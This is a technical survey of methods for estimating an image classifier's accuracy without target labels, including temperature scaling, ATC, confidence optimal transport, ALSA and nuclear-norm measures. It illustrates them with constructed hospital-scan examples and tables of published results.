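Developers usually save several checkpoints during training and choose one to deploy. Without target labels, they might choose the checkpoint with the highest average confidence or the lowest mean entropy on the target images, but either rule can select the most overfitted checkpoint.

The numbers in this table are constructed, not measured. They describe a two-class classifier that gives every target image the same confidence at a given checkpoint:

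| Epoch | Training accuracy | Target accuracy | Average confidence | Mean entropy | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Both rules select epoch 100, where accuracy is three points lower than at epoch 30. Someone with target labels would see the problem in the last column, where the loss rises after epoch 30, but the rules use only the two columns before it.

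The rules sometimes work. Guo and colleagues plotted the entropy of a network's outputs on CIFAR-100 and found that it decreased steadily during training. On a run like that, choosing the lowest entropy means choosing the last checkpoint. In their run where test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, the last checkpoint would have been a good choice, but a developer could have chosen it without looking at any images. Confidence rises whether late training helps or hurts, so a developer can't use it to tell which is happening.

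Choosing between different networks by average confidence can select the less accurate one. In the figures from Hekler and colleagues, if ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence on ImageNet was 76.8%. The older vision transformer's average confidence was at least 78.0%, given its ECE. Average confidence would then favor the vision transformer, which was 4.4 points less accurate.

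### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 reverses the growth of the logits and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. With T = 3, the logits 6, 3 and 0 from the first example become 2, 1 and 0 again. The division doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

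To find the temperature T, a developer runs the trained network on labelled images held out from training and chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such scans and a two-class tumour classifier. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference d between the logits and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). For 500 scans, d is 4 and the classifier is right on 450. For the other 500, d is 2 and it is right on 350, so its overall accuracy is 0.80.

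| T | Confidence where d = 4 | Confidence where d = 2 | Average confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.573 |
| 1.5 | 0.935 | 0.791 | 0.863 | 0.484 |
| 1.98 | 0.883 | 0.733 | 0.808 | 0.470 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.491 |

The loss is lowest at T = 1.98, which lowers the average confidence from 0.931 to 0.808, close to the accuracy. The two groups' average confidences still don't exactly match their accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, because a single value of T cannot correct both. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. They also describe expectation consistency, which instead chooses T so that the average confidence on the labelled images equals the accuracy. Here that gives T = 2.06. This method suits accuracy estimation well, but it guarantees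 a match only on the images used for the fit.

Fitting the temperature T on training images fails if the network already classifies them all correctly. Every reduction in T then lowers the loss, and Mattei and Loureiro show that the best temperature is effectively zero, which would make every confidence 1. Carrell and colleagues found that networks are generally calibrated on their own training images, so if a few training errors remain, the fitted temperature will probably be close to 1 and correct almost nothing.

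A small set of unseen images can cause the same failure by chance. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% probability of making no errors on 50 images. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a safeguard. This would prevent temperature scaling from making a network more confident, but it would also keep it from correcting an underconfident network. For example, Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of ConvNeXt, which is underconfident on ImageNet, from 9.4 to 1.6 points.

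Temperature scaling has only one parameter, which helps it avoid overfitting. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces each logit with a weighted combination of all the logits. For CIFAR-100 it has 10,100 parameters, which they fitted on 5,000 images. Matrix scaling overfitted those images and raised ResNet-110's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%.

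Temperature scaling can also improve the choice of checkpoint when labelled validation images are available. Berta and colleagues divide a classifier's loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of its probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. At epoch 100 in the constructed table, replacing every confidence of 0.98 with 0.83 would reduce the loss from 0.68 to 0.46, so the calibration error is about 0.23 and the refinement error is 0.46.

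For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest values at different epochs. Berta and colleagues recommend applying temperature scaling at every epoch and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after scaling. In tests with two networks on three image datasets, this gave a lower final loss than choosing the checkpoint by its unscaled loss and applying temperature scaling at the end. Choosing the best-calibrated checkpoint works less well. Mukhoti and colleagues found that it improved the test ECE of a cross-entropy network but significantly increased its test error.

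All of these labels come from source data, so the fitted temperature is right for source images, but target images may need a different temperature.

### Consistent relative confidence

Liu (2021), in *Consistent Relative Confidence and Label-Free Model Selection for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposes a way to choose between networks using only their confidences on the unlabelled images. The method subtracts the standard deviation of each network's confidences from their mean and selects the network with the highest result. Subtracting the standard deviation favours networks that are confident on most images over networks that are very confident on some and unsure about others. Liu calls the winner's lead over the runner-up its consistent relative confidence score and treats it as a measure of how reliable the choice is.

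Liu tested the method on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of small clothing images. Each came in five versions: the original, a blurred one, one with an edge filter and two with different amounts of noise. Liu trained one small convolutional network on each version. For each of the ten test sets, Liu then used the method to choose among the five networks trained on the same collection.

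It chose the most accurate network for eight of them. On the noisiest MNIST images, its choice was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the best. On the original FashionMNIST images, it chose the network trained on blurred images, which was 84.5% accurate, over the one trained on the originals, which was 91.1% accurate.

Liu's own count is slightly different because Liu defines the right choice as the network trained on the same version as the test images. By that definition, the method succeeded on the noisiest MNIST images and choosing by the true error rate failed, even though a hospital would prefer the network with fewer errors.

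The score did not clearly identify the wrong selection. It was 0.021 for that selection, on FashionMNIST, but only 0.004 and 0.001 for two correct selections on MNIST.

The experiment was also an easy test in that all candidates had the same architecture and trained for only three epochs, so none could become much more overfitted than the others. Liu requires the candidates to be carefully built, but the method cannot check this. Overfitting raises the mean confidence and, as more confidences approach 1, tends to shrink the standard deviation. Both changes raise the formula's result. In the temperature example, the original confidences of 0.982 and 0.881 give a result of 0.88. Doubling the logits raises this to 0.98, although the predictions, and therefore the accuracy of 0.80, stay the same.

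### Gradient-weight alignment

Another approach looks for signs of overfitting in the training process itself. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, measure whether each training image pushes the network's weights in the direction in which they already point. For training image i, let g_i be the negative gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that would lower the loss on that image fastest, and let w be the current weights. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

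γ_i = (g_i · w) / (‖g_i‖ ‖w‖)

It ranges from −1 to 1. The method computes it for the last layer only, where the gradient is cheap to obtain, and collects the values over a whole epoch. It then combines them into one number:

GWA = mean(γ) / (excess kurtosis(γ) + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and larger when a few images have extreme values. It is in the denominator of GWA, so GWA is lower when a few unusual images have a large influence. With a mean alignment of 0.06, for example, GWA is 0.05 if the excess kurtosis is 0, but 0.02 if it is 1.8. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest GWA, ignoring the first 10% of training.

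A two-class network shows why this measure is less exposed to growing logits than average confidence is. If the last layer has no constant terms, the formula for γ_i reduces to

γ_i = (logit of the correct class − logit of the other class) / (√2 ‖h_i‖ ‖w‖)

where h_i is the list of features that the last layer receives for image i. The alignment is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Tripling the last layer's weights triples both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the alignment unchanged even though the confidence rises. The sign also fits an observation by Hölzl and colleagues: when they trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, nearly all the images they inspected with negative alignment had a wrong label.

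They compared the method with the usual practice of holding back labelled images for validation, training a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt from scratch. These are some of the resulting test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Network and training data | 10% held back | 1% held back | GWA, none held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
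| Transformer, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

GWA did about as well as a validation set. Most of the differences are under a point, and the three runs averaged for a single result sometimes differed by more than that. Some of GWA's advantage over holding back 10% of the images for validation probably comes from having more images to train on. On artificially corrupted ImageNet images, for example, GWA beat that baseline by about 0.7 points, but holding back only 1% beat it by about 0.5.

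Fine-tuning required a different stopping rule. A pretrained network starts with a high GWA, which drops before it rises again, so Hölzl and colleagues first found the low point and then took the maximum after it. Stopping by GWA this way worked better than stopping by the 10% validation set on all three fine-tuning datasets, including by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.9 on a collection of plant and animal photographs.

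The highest mean alignment during training also correlated strongly with test accuracy across runs. But much of the variation in accuracy came from adding wrong labels to the training data, so it is weaker evidence that the measure can rank networks trained on equally good labels.

GWA requires the training labels and access to the training run, though not a validation set. A hospital that receives a finished classifier therefore cannot calculate it. The method also never uses the target images, so it would select the same checkpoint for every hospital, regardless of scanners or patients.

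## Correcting the estimate when the images have changed

Classifiers are usually overconfident on images unlike their training images, even after temperature scaling on source data. Average confidence falls on such images, but accuracy usually falls further. Guillory and colleagues tested twelve ImageNet networks on natural variants of the dataset, including sketches and video frames. Accuracy averaged 23 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Average confidence was off by 9.2 points, so it reflected only part of the drop. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that researchers picked because an ImageNet network misclassified them, accuracy was 87 points lower and average confidence was off by 47.6.

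### Why confidence falls too little

The softmax function compares the classes with one another. If an image looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog, both logits are high and the confidence is low. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, point out that a network can also be wrong because its training data contained no similar images, and softmax outputs capture this poorly. For example, a tissue patch with an unfamiliar stain may produce features that resemble no training patch but still lie well on the "tumour" side of the boundary, so the network gives it a high confidence.

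Networks can also rely on shortcuts that stop working. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, created one by drawing two white bars on some chest X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars were present if the patient had fluid around the lungs and absent if not. In the other 20%, the reverse was true. They built test sets of 1,000 images in which the share following the 80% rule ranged from 0 to 100%. The network was less confident on images that broke the rule, so average confidence fell as these became more common, but it stayed above the accuracy. When more than 80% of the test images followed the rule, however, average confidence was below the accuracy.

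Temperature scaling on source data removes only the overconfidence already present on that data. Garg and colleagues measured its effect for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. Scaling reduced the error of average confidence from 18.1 to 6.0 points on natural variants of ImageNet, but only from 41.7 to 29.9 points on Nonliving-26. Nonliving-26 is part of BREEDS, a benchmark whose target images can show new varieties of a familiar class, as when a network that learned "dog" from golden retrievers is tested on huskies.

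### Difference of confidences

Guillory and colleagues propose subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. Let A_S be the accuracy on labelled source images held out from training, and let C_S and C_T be the average confidences on source and target images. The estimate is

estimated target accuracy = A_S − (C_S − C_T) = C_T − (C_S − A_S)

The second form shows that the method subtracts the source overconfidence from the target's average confidence. The estimate is therefore correct if the classifier is overconfident by the same number of percentage points on both datasets. If temperature scaling has already made C_S equal to A_S, the correction is zero and the estimate is the target's average confidence.

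Suppose a classifier is right on eight of ten source images, and its confidences on these and on ten target images are as follows:

| Images | Confidences, from highest to lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Source | .99, .97, .95, .92, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60, .50 | .818 |
| Target | .98, .93, .88, .75, .66, .62, .58, .55, .50, .45 | .690 |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 69%. Confidence fell by 12.8 points, so the difference of confidences gives 80 − 12.8 = 67.2%.

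A second version does not assume that accuracy and confidence fall by the same amount. It requires several labelled sets of changed images, which developers can make by corrupting source images with noise or blur. They fit a straight line to these sets and use it to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. On the natural ImageNet variants, the simple version had an average error of 7.2 points and the fitted version 5.0, compared with 9.2 for average confidence.

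A line fitted to one kind of change can be wrong for another. On ImageNet-A, the line fitted to artificial corruptions was still off by 38.9 points, and a line fitted to natural variants was off by 29.3. The simple version did no better there than average confidence. Even when the line was fitted to some artificial corruptions and applied to others, its estimates for two kinds of blur were less accurate than average confidence.

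### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidences. Garg and colleagues choose a threshold so that the share of source images with confidence above it equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target images with confidence above the same threshold. The method also works with other scores, such as the negative entropy of the class probabilities.

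In the example, eight of the ten source images must have confidences above the threshold, so it can be .65. Five of the target confidences are above .65, so the estimate is 50%. This is much lower than the other two estimates because half the target confidences are between .45 and .62. Average confidence counts these five images as 2.7 correct predictions in total, while ATC counts none of them as correct.

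The example can't show which estimate is right, because the target labels are unknown. Of the three, 69% is the best estimate if the classifier is calibrated on the target distribution, and 67% is the best if the classifier is as overconfident there as on the source. ATC is right if the share of predictions above the threshold still equals the accuracy. The threshold is also uncertain because there are only ten source images. Any value between .60 and .70 fits them equally well, and ATC's estimate varies from 40% to 60% across that range. A real application needs far more source images.

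ATC's estimate is accurate when there are as many errors above the threshold as correct predictions below it. Garg and colleagues use a simple model to show when this still holds after the images change. In their model, a classifier adds up two pieces of evidence: a real sign of disease, which always points to the correct class, and a shortcut, which usually does.

Suppose the strength of the real sign is spread evenly between 1 and 9, the shortcut has a strength of 4, and confidence depends on the size of their total. When the shortcut points the right way, the prediction is correct and the total is at least 5. When it points the wrong way, the classifier is wrong if the real sign is weaker than 4, which is true of 37.5% of these scans. A threshold of 1.5 on the size of the total also excludes 37.5% of these scans, those with a real sign between 2.5 and 5.5. Half of the excluded predictions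 are correct, but there are equally many confident errors on scans with a real sign below 2.5, so the two percentages match.

If the share of scans with a misleading shortcut rises from 20% to 60%, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 77.5%, and the ATC estimate falls by the same amount. But suppose the real sign is also fainter at the new hospital, with strengths between 1 and 5. The classifier is then wrong on 75% of the scans with a misleading shortcut, but the threshold excludes only 62.5% of them. Accuracy is therefore 55%, but the ATC estimate is 62.5%.

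Garg and colleagues also compared the methods on real images. These are some of their average errors for DenseNet-121, in percentage points, all after temperature scaling. ATC uses negative entropy.

| Target images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural variants | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
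| Satellite images from new years and regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living-17, new varieties | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. On the corrupted ImageNet images, ATC did better with maximum confidence as its score than with negative entropy, and was off by 2.5 points. On the natural variants, it did better with negative entropy (off by 0.8 points, against 2.2 with maximum confidence).

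ATC has no general advantage over averaging the confidences when the classifier stays calibrated. Averaging was much more accurate in the two-feature experiment with a straight boundary described earlier.

### Confidence optimal transport

Average confidence treats each image's predicted class as its most plausible label, even when the predictions together are implausible. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a tumour, but the classifier labels 80% of scans "tumour". At least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, however high its confidence. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that on corrupted CIFAR images, average confidence was least accurate when the predicted class shares were furthest from the true ones.

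Confidence optimal transport (COT) assumes that each class makes up the same share of the target data as of the source data. It assigns labels to the target images in those proportions, choosing the labels with the highest total probability according to the classifier. The estimated accuracy is the average probability of the assigned labels. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to match one distribution to another at the lowest cost. Here, the cost for an image is one minus the probability of its assigned label.

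For example, suppose half the source scans show a tumour, and the classifier gives ten target scans these tumour probabilities: .95, .90, .90, .85, .80, .75, .70, .60, .20 and .10. It predicts "tumour" for eight of them, and its average confidence is 81.5%. COT can assign only five tumour labels, so it gives them to the first five scans and assigns "normal" to the rest. The next three scans then contribute .25, .30 and .40 to the average instead of .75, .70 and .60, which lowers the estimate to 70.5%.

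COT's estimate of accuracy is never higher than the average confidence, because average confidence uses the most probable label for every image, but it can still be too high. In the example, if five of the scans show a tumour, the accuracy is at most 70%, so the error rate is at least 30%. Lu and colleagues prove that if class shares are unchanged, COT's estimated error rate is at least half the minimum that the predicted shares imply, which is 15% here. Average confidence has no such lower limit. However, COT cannot detect errors that leave the shares intact. If a classifier mislabels equal numbers of tumour and normal scans, the predicted shares are right and COT gives the same estimate as average confidence.

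A variant called COTT adds a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of source images with costs at or above it equals the source error rate. The share of target images at or above the same threshold is the estimated target error rate. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Lu and colleagues measured average estimation errors of 10.8 percentage points for average confidence, 6.6 for ATC with entropy, 2.1 for COT and 2.6 for COTT. For new varieties in Nonliving-26, the errors were 31.4, 16.6, 17.8 and 10.5, in the same order. In some of the Nonliving-26 tests, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% when the network was wrong on nearly every image.

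These benchmarks suit COT because their source and target class shares are equal, but hospitals often differ in the share of their patients who are ill. If the tumour classifier in the example were calibrated at the new hospital, the expected share of tumours there would be 67.5%, the mean of the ten probabilities. The average confidence of 81.5% would then be the correct estimate of accuracy, and COT's estimate would be 11 points too low solely because of label shift.

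On online comments whose class shares differed between source and target, COTT overestimated the error rate and was off by 4.7 points. Average confidence was off by 1.5 points, and COT without the threshold by 1.2. Lu and colleagues also tested small changes in class shares by drawing new shares at random, which typically moved each CIFAR-10 class's share about four points from its original 10%. On the corrupted images, this raised COTT's estimation error from 1.7 to 4.0 points and COT's from 2.2 to 2.8, while ATC with entropy was off by 3.1.

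### Checking the distance from the source data

All the methods so far use only the classifier's outputs, so they can miss confident errors on images unlike any in the source data. Roschewitz and Glocker add a check on the features that the last layer receives. For each image, they calculate the average distance to the 25 training images with the closest features. They set the limit at the distance that 99% of labelled source images held out from training fall below. A target image counts as correct only if its confidence is above the ATC threshold and its distance is below this limit.

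If the target images with confidences .93 and .66 in the ten-image example were too far from the training images, the estimate would fall from 50% to 30%. A refined version sets a separate distance limit for each class, because some classes' images are more tightly clustered than others'.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested the method on 13 classification tasks, with between 18 and 259 networks for each. In Camelyon17, the tumour task with patches from different hospitals, the proportion of errors was extremely high among target patches in a region of feature space with few source images. Across all the tasks, the version with class-specific limits reduced estimation error by a median of 30% compared with ATC and 27% compared with COT. The method was the most accurate on 10 of the 13 tasks.

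The check assumes that the classifier gets every distant image wrong, so it can only lower the estimate. The estimate can be too low when a change moves the features without affecting the predictions. If a new scanner shifted every image past the limit, the estimated accuracy would be zero, even if the classifier still got most of them right. ATC without the check did better on one of the 13 tasks, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras in new locations. The check also requires the training images' features, which a hospital would have to get from the developer.

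### Anchors in logit space

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each prediction is correct from its logits instead of its confidence. Softmax discards some of the information in the logits, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. In a test with two kinds of bird, predictions with similar confidence were more reliable for one class than for the other, and the position of the logits helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

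ALSA learns a set of reference points, called anchors, from labelled source images held out from training. Each anchor j has a position a_j in the space of logits, a peak value p_j, and a number v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades. Anchors with positive peaks mark regions where predictions tend to be correct, and those with negative peaks mark regions where they tend to be wrong. For an image with logits z, the total influence is

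I(z) = Σ_j p_j exp(−v_j² d(z, a_j)²)

where d is the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between z and a_j. The function 1/(1 + exp(−I)) turns this total into a probability of being correct, and the average over the target images is the estimated accuracy. Suppose an image is at distance 0.1 from an anchor with peak 3 and at distance 0.3 from one with peak −2, and v is 5 for both. The influences are about 2.34 and −0.21, so the probability is 0.89.

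When no anchor has much influence on an image, the formula would give a probability near 50%. ALSA instead uses 1/c, the chance that a random guess among c classes is correct. ALSA is therefore less severe than the distance check, which counts every distant image as wrong.

The cosine distance does not depend on the length of the logit vector, so doubling all the logits raises the confidence but leaves ALSA's estimate unchanged. This also means that ALSA cannot use a general shrinking of the logits as a sign that accuracy has dropped. The method assumes that predictions with logits in a given direction are correct as often on target images as on source images. If this changes, as it generally does under label shift, the anchors give the wrong probabilities.

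The average errors below, in percentage points, come from the comparison by Liu and colleagues. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 contain new photographs collected to resemble the original datasets. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C contain artificially corrupted images, MNIST-M has digits on coloured backgrounds, and Office-31 has office objects from three image sources.

| Target images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC | COT | ALSA |
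|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100C | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| MNIST-M | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |

ATC was accurate on the photographs closest to the source data, but on Office-31 it was off by 41.6 points, a larger error than average confidence gave. COT had the lowest error on CIFAR-100C and the highest on ImageNetV2. ALSA was the only method whose error stayed below 10 points on every dataset, though it was clearly worse than ATC on CIFAR-10C and ImageNetV2.

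A small change to ALSA can also greatly change its error. In the version in the table, an anchor's influence fades with squared distance, and the estimate was off by 4.19 points on CIFAR-10.2, another set of new photographs. A version that uses distance instead was off by 0.61 points. On CIFAR-10.1, the version in the table was more accurate, with an error of 1.22 points compared with 2.83. A hospital without target labels would have no way to tell which version to use.

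### Class imbalance

A single correction for all classes can be wrong for each of them. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 source scans "normal", with an average confidence of 0.95, and is right on 93% of them. It labels the other 100 "tumour", with an average confidence of 0.60, and is right on 78%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 91.5%, so the difference of confidences makes no correction. At a new hospital, it labels 600 scans "normal" and 400 "tumour", with the same confidences and the same accuracy in each group. Its accuracy there is 87%, but the estimate is 81%. Subtracting 2 points from the "normal" confidences and adding 18 to the "tumour" ones would give the correct estimate.

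Li and colleagues built this idea into MOVAL, a software tool that fits a separate correction for each predicted class. The correction is a temperature, a difference of confidences or an ATC threshold, depending on the method. MOVAL chooses it so that the estimated accuracy equals the true accuracy on the source images with that predicted class. The correction is unreliable for a class with few source images, so MOVAL can also combine several rare classes and fit one correction for the group.

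They tested it on three classification tasks with 197 shifts in total. Two used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, and the target images were artificially corrupted. The third used a network trained on one collection of skin photographs and tested on seven others from different institutions. Averaged over the three tasks, class-specific thresholds reduced ATC's error from 4.38 to 3.50 points. When temperature scaling came before ATC, making both steps class-specific reduced the error from 4.45 to 2.93. The gains were smaller for temperature scaling alone (7.33 to 7.06) and for the difference of confidences (10.40 to 9.76).

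Class-specific corrections helped more when rare classes became common in the target data. In one test, where the target data contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, they reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful. Across the main tests, they reduced it from 6.64 to 5.81 points.

### Measures other than accuracy

With two classes, all the usual measures can be calculated from four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Flühmann and colleagues estimate these by applying ATC or the difference of confidences separately to the positive and negative predictions, which gives an estimate of the share of each group that is correct. Multiplying each share by the size of its group gives the true positives and true negatives, and the remaining predictions in each group are the false positives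 and false negatives.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 of 1,000 scans "tumour" and the rest "normal", and the method estimates that 60% of the "tumour" predictions and 97% of the "normal" ones are correct. The estimated counts are then 60 true positives, 40 false positives, 873 true negatives and 27 false negatives. Accuracy is 93.3%, and sensitivity, the share of tumours found, is 60/87, or 69%. If 96% of the "normal" predictions were correct, accuracy would fall to 92.4% and sensitivity to 62.5%. A small error in the estimated share of correct "normal" predictions can therefore cause a large error in sensitivity.

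Flühmann and colleagues tested this on three public collections of chest X-rays, of 112,000 to 223,000 images each. For each collection they trained three classifiers, one each for fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then estimated each classifier's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections. The table gives the average errors of the estimates for the other two collections, in percentage points. "Single" means the method uses one correction for all predictions, fitted to the measure in question, and "separate" means it treats positive and negative predictions separately.

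| Measure | Average confidence | ATC, single | ATC, separate | Difference of confidences, single | Difference of confidences, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 47.6 | 23.6 | 14.8 | 19.2 | 15.5 |
| Sensitivity | 12.4 | 16.0 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 18.8 |
| Specificity | 10.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| AUC | 7.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Separate thresholds more than halved ATC's error for accuracy, but its estimates of precision and sensitivity were still off by more than 10 points. Average confidence was unusable for precision even on held-out images from the classifiers' own collections, where there was no shift. It was off by 47 points for precision but only 2.4 for accuracy, because most predictions were negative and their confidences were much closer to the truth than those of positive predictions.

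Li and colleagues found similar limits. Averaged over their methods and tasks, class-specific corrections reduced the error in estimated sensitivity from 20.4 to 15.0 points, in precision from 31.2 to 27.0, and in AUC from 9.2 to 6.0.

All the methods that Flühmann and colleagues tested failed under label shift. The researchers took the classifier for fluid around the lungs and resampled its test images so that the share of patients with the condition ranged from 5% to 95%. In the original collection, the share was 38%. The estimates were accurate near 38% and got worse further from it. Single corrections worked well for sensitivity and specificity, but mainly because label shift changes neither, so a constant estimate stays right. Separate corrections did better for precision, though the errors were still large.

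Correcting each class separately is not enough in the dark-patch example. Every "tumour" prediction has a confidence of 0.75 before and after the label shift, so the class-specific difference of confidences leaves the estimated precision at 75% when the true precision has fallen to 25%. A hospital with good reason to assume label shift should use a method designed for it. As Garg and colleagues explain, the hospital can estimate the new class frequencies from the unlabelled images and reweight the labelled source images to match. In the example, the classifier is right on 90% of patients with a tumour and 70% of those without one. With an estimated tumour share of 10%, the estimated accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%, which is correct.

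## Other statistics of the outputs: class spread, logits, energy and gradients

A classifier can fail on new images while staying confident about every one. Suppose a new scanner makes a tumour classifier label every scan "normal" with confidence 0.99. Its average confidence is 99%, but if half the patients have a tumour, its accuracy is 50%. Average thresholded confidence would also miss the failure if its threshold were below 0.99. The predicted classes reveal it, because the classifier never predicts "tumour".

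### Class spread and the nuclear norm

In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) define dispersity as how evenly a classifier's predictions are spread across the classes. They first measured it alone, as the entropy of the predicted-class frequencies. For each of four ImageNet networks, its rank correlation with accuracy was above 0.95 across 95 corrupted versions of the test images (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths). Their explanation is that a distribution shift often pushes the features of many images into a few clusters, which the classifier then assigns to a few classes.

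The nuclear norm of the prediction matrix captures spread and confidence in one number. Each row of this matrix holds the class probabilities for one image, with one column per class. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along perpendicular directions. If all the rows are the same, only one singular value is above zero. For n images and K classes, the nuclear norm is at most √(min(n, K) × n), and dividing by this maximum gives a score that doesn't depend directly on the number of images.

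When each prediction puts all its probability on one class, the singular values are the square roots of the numbers of images assigned to each class. For nine images split evenly among three classes, the nuclear norm is √3 + √3 + √3 = 5.20. If all nine are assigned to one class, the norm is √9 = 3.

| Predictions for nine images | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
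| Certain, split 3/3/3 | 1.00 | 5.20 | 1.00 |
| Certain, split 6/2/1 | 1.00 | 4.86 | 0.94 |
| Certain, split 9/0/0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, split 3/3/3 | 0.80 | 4.16 | 0.80 |
| Probability 1/3 for every class | 0.33 | 1.73 | 0.33 |

In the fourth row, the normalised score equals the average confidence. This holds whenever the predictions are split evenly among the classes, all have the same confidence and spread the remaining probability equally over the other classes. The nuclear norm therefore does not protect against overfitting. If growing logits raise the confidence in the fourth row from 0.80 to 0.95, the score also rises to 0.95, although the predicted classes stay the same.

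Like confidence optimal transport, the nuclear norm misses errors that leave the predicted class shares unchanged. If a classifier always mistakes the first class for the second, the second for the third and the third for the first, its accuracy is zero, but its nuclear norm score on a balanced dataset can be 1. Deng and colleagues found a milder problem on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that varies the objects' rotation, background and viewpoint. Networks often misclassified these images with high confidence, which made the nuclear norm too high for their accuracy.

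To turn the score into an estimate of accuracy, a developer has to fit a line to labelled sets of corrupted source images, as in the fitted version of the difference of confidences. Because of this step, the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. Deng and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 0.4, which makes a network more confident, because they found that a low temperature strengthened the correlation with accuracy for every method they tested.

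### Unbalanced target classes

The nuclear norm is highest when predictions are evenly spread across the classes, so it penalises correct predictions on unbalanced data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 screening scans show a tumour. A classifier that is certain and always right has a normalised score of 0.80. A second classifier that is equally certain but labels 300 scans "tumour" scores 0.98, although at least 280 of its predictions are wrong. Choosing by the nuclear norm would therefore select the second classifier, whose accuracy is at most 72%.

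Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance in 2023 and 2025, using a vision transformer and corrupted ImageNet images. They made some classes rarer than others and compared the results with a line fitted to balanced data. The nuclear norm stayed reliable when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, but not at 20% or 10%. In the 2025 tests, average confidence and the difference of confidences stayed reliable throughout, while measures of class spread alone did poorly at every level of imbalance. In the screening example, the rarer class has 2% as many images as the other, a far stronger imbalance than any in these tests.

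One attempted correction replaces K in the maximum with a smaller number of common classes, based on estimated class frequencies. It improved the results for the vision transformer, but it relies on a constant that Deng and colleagues chose by trial for 1,000 classes. It also can't change the ranking of models that share the same estimated frequencies, because it multiplies all their scores by the same factor.

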